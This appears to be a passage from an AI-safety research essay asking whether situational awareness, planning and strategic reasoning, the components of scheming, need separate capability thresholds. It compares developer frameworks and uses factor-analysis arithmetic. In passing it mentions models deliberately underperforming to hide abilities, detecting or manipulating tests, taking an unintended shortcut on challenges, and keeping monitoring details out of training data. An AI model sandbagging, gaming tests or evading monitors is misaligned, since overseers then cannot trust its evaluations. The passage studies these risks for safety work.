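As of October 2026, no published factor analysis appears to include separate tests of situational awareness, planning and strategic reasoning. AwarenessBench comes closest, with an evaluation-awareness test, a block-stacking task and 156 theory-of-mind questions. But Li and colleagues count block-stacking as part of situational awareness, and theory of mind is only one part of strategic reasoning. They also removed every theory-of-mind question that GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-72B all answered correctly, which lowers the scores of those models and probably of closely related models with similar strengths.

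A study would also need more than one test of each component. With only three tests, a single factor can reproduce almost any set of positive correlations, as it did for the two sets of games and LMArena.

Without a joint analysis, it is too early to conclude that the three components are a single ability, or that they form a group factor, a "scheming ability" that varies partly independently of general capability. It is also too early to say which component follows general capability most closely, because the planning results come from models released over more than three years, the game results come mostly from recent models, and each study used a different general capability score or none.

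Each component's correlation with general capability doesn't settle how the components relate to each other either. If two components correlate with general capability at *a* and *b*, the correlation between them can lie anywhere in the range

*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

If planning correlated with general capability at 0.9 and strategic reasoning correlated with it at 0.75, the correlation between planning and strategic reasoning could be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.96. Even if both correlated with general capability at 0.95, their correlation with each other could be anywhere from 0.81 to 1.

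## One threshold or several

Developers are already setting capability thresholds without a joint analysis of situational awareness, planning and strategic reasoning. They therefore have to choose between one threshold for general capability and a separate threshold for each of these components.

The argument for a single threshold is valid, but both of its assumptions are too strong. The first is that separate thresholds help only if models can reach them at different times. The second is that models can't do this if a strong common factor drives all the components. If both were true, one threshold on the general score would be enough, and the developer could skip three more sets of tests. But separate thresholds can be useful even when models reach them together, and models can reach two thresholds at different times even when a single ability determines both.

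### One ability, different dates

The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index shows how models can pass two tests of the same ability at different dates. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, gives it as

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)).

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

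Suppose two benchmarks have α = 1 and difficulties of 0 and 2. A model with a capability of 1 scores 73% on the easier benchmark and 27% on the harder one. If the pass mark is 50%, models pass the easier benchmark at a capability of 0 and the harder one at 2. If a developer's models improve by one unit a year, they would pass the two benchmarks two years apart, even though both benchmarks rank every model in the same order.

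The choice of pass mark can also separate the dates. If both benchmarks have the same difficulty, but α is 1 for one and 2 for the other, models pass the steeper benchmark 0.7 units earlier with a pass mark of 80%, and 0.7 units later with a pass mark of 20%, like the one Phuong and colleagues use for their challenges.

Thresholds for scheming probably differ in difficulty. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind argues that to cause severe harm through misalignment, a model would need only basic situational awareness but would have to match the most skilled humans at stealth. If one ability determined both, models would reach the required situational awareness long before the required stealth.

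### How far apart residuals can push the dates

Residuals, the parts of scores that general capability doesn't predict, add further gaps. This example uses invented numbers, with all values in standard deviations. The two thresholds are equally hard to reach, and both components have a loading of 0.85.

| | Situational awareness | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Residual | +0.5 | −0.5 |
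| General capability needed | (2.0 − 0.5)/0.85 ≈ 1.76 | (2.0 + 0.5)/0.85 ≈ 2.94 |

The developer's models cross the situational awareness threshold 1.18 units of general capability before the planning threshold. This gap lasts 14 months if general capability rises by one unit a year, or 7 months if it rises by two. The gap would disappear only if the developer released models in large steps, for example by going straight from a general capability of 1.7 to 3.0.

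With this loading, the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.53, so a residual of 0.5 is ordinary. A model is less likely to be that far above the prediction on one component and that far below it on the other. If the two residuals are unrelated, they would differ by at least 1.0 in about 18% of models. The next table gives the average gap for several loadings, assuming that residuals are normally distributed and stay the same as a developer's models improve.

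| Loading of both components | Average gap at one unit a year | Average gap at two units a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 14 months | 7 months |
| 0.85 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 0.95 | 4 months | 2 months |
| 0.99 | 2 months | 1 month |

The dates are close together only if the loadings are close to 1, and real loadings are usually lower. Epoch AI's benchmarks, for example, have a median correlation of 0.90 with its general index. Some of each residual is measurement error, which affects when a crossing is measured but not when models gain the ability. If the tests have a reliability of 0.9 and the loadings are 0.85, removing this error would shorten the average gap from about 8 months to about 7. The gaps would shrink further if the components share a group factor, because a model that was better at one than its general ability predicts would then tend to be better at the other too.

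### What a general score can miss

At a general capability of 1.76, the predicted score on either component is 0.85 × 1.76, or 1.5. That is 0.5 below the threshold, so a developer relying on the prediction would conclude that the model hadn't reached it. But a residual 0.95 standard deviations above zero is enough to make up the difference, and the residual is at least that large about 17% of the time.

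If all three components were predicted to be 0.5 below their thresholds, and their residuals were unrelated, the chance that at least one was already above would be 43%, and the chance that all three were would be only 0.5%. The second figure matters if scheming needs all three components, because a model then can't scheme effectively until it has the last one. A developer may therefore be able to rely on the component that lags, but identifying it takes separate tests rather than a general score. Separate tests also give warning when the first component crosses its threshold, which in the two-component example happens 14 months before the model has both.

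A developer could allow for the uncertainty by setting the general threshold lower. To keep the chance of a missed crossing at 5% for one component, it would have to start safeguards at a general capability of 1.33. The average model reaches the component threshold at 2.35, so if general capability grows by one unit a year, the safeguards would typically start about a year too early. Safeguards can be expensive to run. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

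### Different safeguards for different abilities

Google DeepMind already has separate thresholds for models that have substantially accelerated AI development and models that could fully automate the work of any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities. In its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind explains that the two capabilities would probably appear together, but that either one alone could increase some risks. To protect models from theft, it recommends security level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

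The components of scheming could call for different safeguards too. A model with strong situational awareness might behave differently when it recognises a test, so its developer would need more realistic tests. Strong planning might be a reason to limit how long an agent works before a person checks its work. If a model is good at strategic reasoning, its developer might keep details of how it monitors the model out of the training data.

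A supporter of the single threshold could reply that a developer can attach all three safeguards to one general score. That works as long as the components appear together, but not if the developer tries to suppress one of them, for example by removing documents about AI testing from the training data. If training can separate the components, this could lower situational awareness without changing the general score. The developer would need a separate test to find out whether it had worked.

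### The best case for a general score

General benchmarks take little extra work because developers run them anyway. A test of situational awareness takes time to build and can give an imprecise result, such as Gemini 3 Pro's 3 out of 11. A general score combines many benchmarks, so the errors in individual tests partly cancel. Developers can also calculate it for each new version of a model before deciding whether to run slower tests, and can sometimes forecast it before training a larger model.

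A general score can also help detect a misleading component score. Suppose general capability predicts a planning score of 2.1, but the model gets 0.9. Only about 1% of models should fall that far below the prediction. The model may really be poor at planning, but it may also have had trouble with the answer format, lacked a tool it needed or deliberately underperformed. To hide its planning ability without creating such a discrepancy, a model would also have to do worse on the general benchmarks. The developer should still expect some false alarms, since an average of 0.7 out of 60 component scores would be this low by chance.

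The two kinds of evidence work best together. In the earlier example, a developer with only the general score faced a 17% chance that a model predicted to score 1.5 was already above the threshold of 2.0. If the model also scored 1.5 on a planning test whose error had a standard deviation of 0.3, that chance would fall to about 3%.

This is a good reason to use a general score to decide when to test, and Google DeepMind does something similar. It assesses a new frontier model against all its thresholds before the first external release, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions, it first checks whether capability has changed materially, looking at general benchmarks and at the model's origin, size and input types. It may also run shortened versions of its dangerous-capability tests. If the change could undermine its reasons for judging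 the model's risks acceptable, it repeats the full assessment.

### Training that breaks the link

The 17% figure applies only to models trained in roughly the same way as the ones used to estimate the loading. Suppose a developer trains a model heavily on negotiation and other strategic games, which raises its strategic reasoning by 1.0 but leaves its general score unchanged. A model whose general score predicts that it is 0.5 below the threshold would then have an 83% chance of being above it. This could happen often in Epoch AI's "contingent" world of independent abilities but should be rare in its "deep" world.

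The reinforcement learning studies described earlier make such a break plausible, since training on one kind of problem improved some skills and worsened others. Gemini 3 Pro improved greatly in cybersecurity, but the improvement didn't extend to the components of scheming. It solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, though it used an unintended shortcut on two of them. On the tests of situational awareness and stealth, Google DeepMind found no consistent improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro and, in many cases, lower scores. The counts are small, and the comparison doesn't show which differences in training were responsible. A break in which the components improved faster than the general score would be more dangerous than this one, because a developer watching only the general score would have no reason to look for it.

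A framework can reduce this risk by requiring new component tests whenever a developer changes training to target a component, regardless of the general score. Google DeepMind's reassessment rule covers "meaningful new capabilities" as well as better performance, so it could apply here. But someone would first have to notice the new capability, and general benchmarks might not reveal it.

### An index with no natural unit

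Lewis raises the separate problem that general capability has no natural unit. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase in temperature as a rise from 20 to 30, but there is no comparable reason to think that a 10-point gain on a capability index always represents the same improvement. A model's score also depends on the choice of scale. Epoch AI originally scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and now scores it at 150.

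The spacing between models also depends on Epoch's assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. When α is 1, a rise from 27% to 50% always counts as one unit, and a rise from 27% to 88% counts as three. Other curves can fit the scores equally well and give different distances. The order of the models is more robust. Lewis reports that the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' ranks on it.

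A threshold requires only that the general scale rank models in order. In the example with two components, stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others would change the values 1.76 and 2.94, but the models would still cross the thresholds in the same order and on the same dates. The scale's lack of a fixed unit matters when a developer tries to forecast those dates or decide how large a safety margin to leave.

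Whether we expect the next model to cross a threshold can depend on the scale we use to measure progress. In the figures Lewis uses, METR's 50% time horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose a framework required safeguards at 24 hours, or 1,440 minutes. The remaining distance in minutes is 1.7 times the last step, so another step of the same size would leave the next model below the threshold. But if we count doublings instead, the remaining distance is only 0.8 times the last step, and the next model would cross the threshold. Neither scale is obviously the right one for capability.

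Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for automated AI research that depends on such a choice. Models can reach it if the rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities" doubles and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. The policy defines a doubled rate as making two years' progress, at the earlier pace, in one year. Its example uses computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, which have natural units. If together they normally grow ninefold in a year, a doubled rate means growing 81-fold. With a capability measure, the answer can depend on the scale. If a time horizon went from 2 to 4 hours last year and reaches 8 hours this year, this year's gain is twice last year's in hours, but each year's gain is one doubling.

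The choice of benchmarks can even change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A scores 3 in coding and 1 in language, and model B scores 2 and 2.5. With equal weights, A averages 2.0 and B averages 2.25, so only B is above a threshold of 2.2. If new benchmarks raise the weight of coding to three quarters, A averages 2.5 and B about 2.1, so only A is above it. Lewis suggests that something like this may have exaggerated the index's acceleration in 2024, when reasoning models arrived together with many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Scores on the newer benchmarks rise about 1.5 times as steeply with capability as scores on the older ones. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, but it means that part of a change from one unit a year to two could come from the tests.

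A developer can avoid most of these problems by defining its trigger without units. For example, it could retest the components whenever a model outscores a named earlier model on a fixed set of benchmarks. This only requires ranking the models, and new benchmarks can't change the ranking. But the best models will eventually score close to 100% on a fixed set, so the developer would have to replace the set from time to time.

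### How current frameworks treat the components

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have thresholds that relate to scheming, but none sets a separate threshold for situational awareness, planning or strategic reasoning, and none relies on a general capability score alone. OpenAI's thresholds are in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

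| Developer | Threshold | What it combines | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | One tracked level | Situational awareness and stealth | Periodic assessments of misalignment risk |
| OpenAI | Three tiers for loss of control | Autonomy, situational awareness and deception | A judgement about whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Anthropic | One threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Reliance on the system, its access, autonomy and subterfuge | An account of capabilities, monitoring and risk in published reports |

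Google DeepMind's initial approach was exploratory. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) described two levels of "instrumental reasoning", or reasoning about the means to an end. A model would reach the lower level if it had enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, the company couldn't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It would reach the higher level if the company still couldn't rule this out when monitoring the model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind called the levels illustrative and set no criteria for accepting the risk.

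Version 3.1, from April 2026, drops the higher level and keeps the lower one almost word for word as a *tracked capability level*, meaning one at which significant but not severe harm becomes possible. Once a model reaches this level, Google DeepMind will periodically assess the risk from misalignment, including in high-risk uses inside the company, such as automating AI research. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. It can also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the relevant propensities, so its response to a model reaching this capability threshold depends partly on how the model tends to behave.

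A joint level makes sense if the danger requires both abilities. But a model reaches it only once it has both, so the level gives no warning when one develops before the other. Google DeepMind also hasn't published a pass mark for the level. Gemini 3 Pro solved 1 of 4 stealth challenges and 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges, and the company judged that it lacked the necessary competence in both. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, calls the definition "notably vague" and says it isn't clear which evaluations would determine whether a model meets it. Publishing a pass mark for each ability would address that criticism and give early warning, even if the company kept a single joint level for its safeguards.

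OpenAI's tiers come closer to assuming a common factor. A model in tier 1 can reliably complete complex tasks with many steps, shows basic situational awareness when prompted, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios. A model in tier 3 surpasses the best human experts on most complex projects and has "nuanced" situational awareness. The tier 2 description doesn't include situational awareness. The tiers are simple to use if these abilities rise together, but the descriptions include no rule for classifying a model with tier 3 situational awareness and tier 1 task performance. OpenAI says the tiers are exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement.

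A system reaches Anthropic's threshold only if people rely on it heavily and it has extensive access to sensitive assets, in addition to "moderate" capacity for autonomous operation and subterfuge. The first two conditions depend on how the system is used, not on its capabilities. The same model could therefore cross the threshold because a company gave it more access, with no change in its general capability score or its scores on the three components. Anthropic also acknowledges that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, which would make low component scores harder to trust.

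Developers have also used thresholds in other areas to trigger work on misalignment. Before it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic required a written case on misalignment risks once a model crossed a threshold for AI research. OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has full thresholds for three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It includes two behaviours related to scheming, deliberate underperformance and undermining safeguards, only as research categories. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes these as emerging risks that are poorly understood or hard to test for. According to the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, only the cybersecurity threshold triggers safeguards against misalignment.

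OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August 2026, as Constantin reported, but was still applying the cybersecurity threshold in September. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the critical level, which requires stronger safeguards. If a cybersecurity threshold triggers safeguards against misalignment, it has the same weakness as a general capability score, because it works only if cybersecurity skill and the components of scheming rise together. They didn't in Gemini 3 Pro, which reached Google DeepMind's early-warning level for cybersecurity but remained below the level for situational awareness and stealth. A cybersecurity trigger would have activated the safeguards early for that model, but would activate them late for a model with more situational awareness and less training in cybersecurity.
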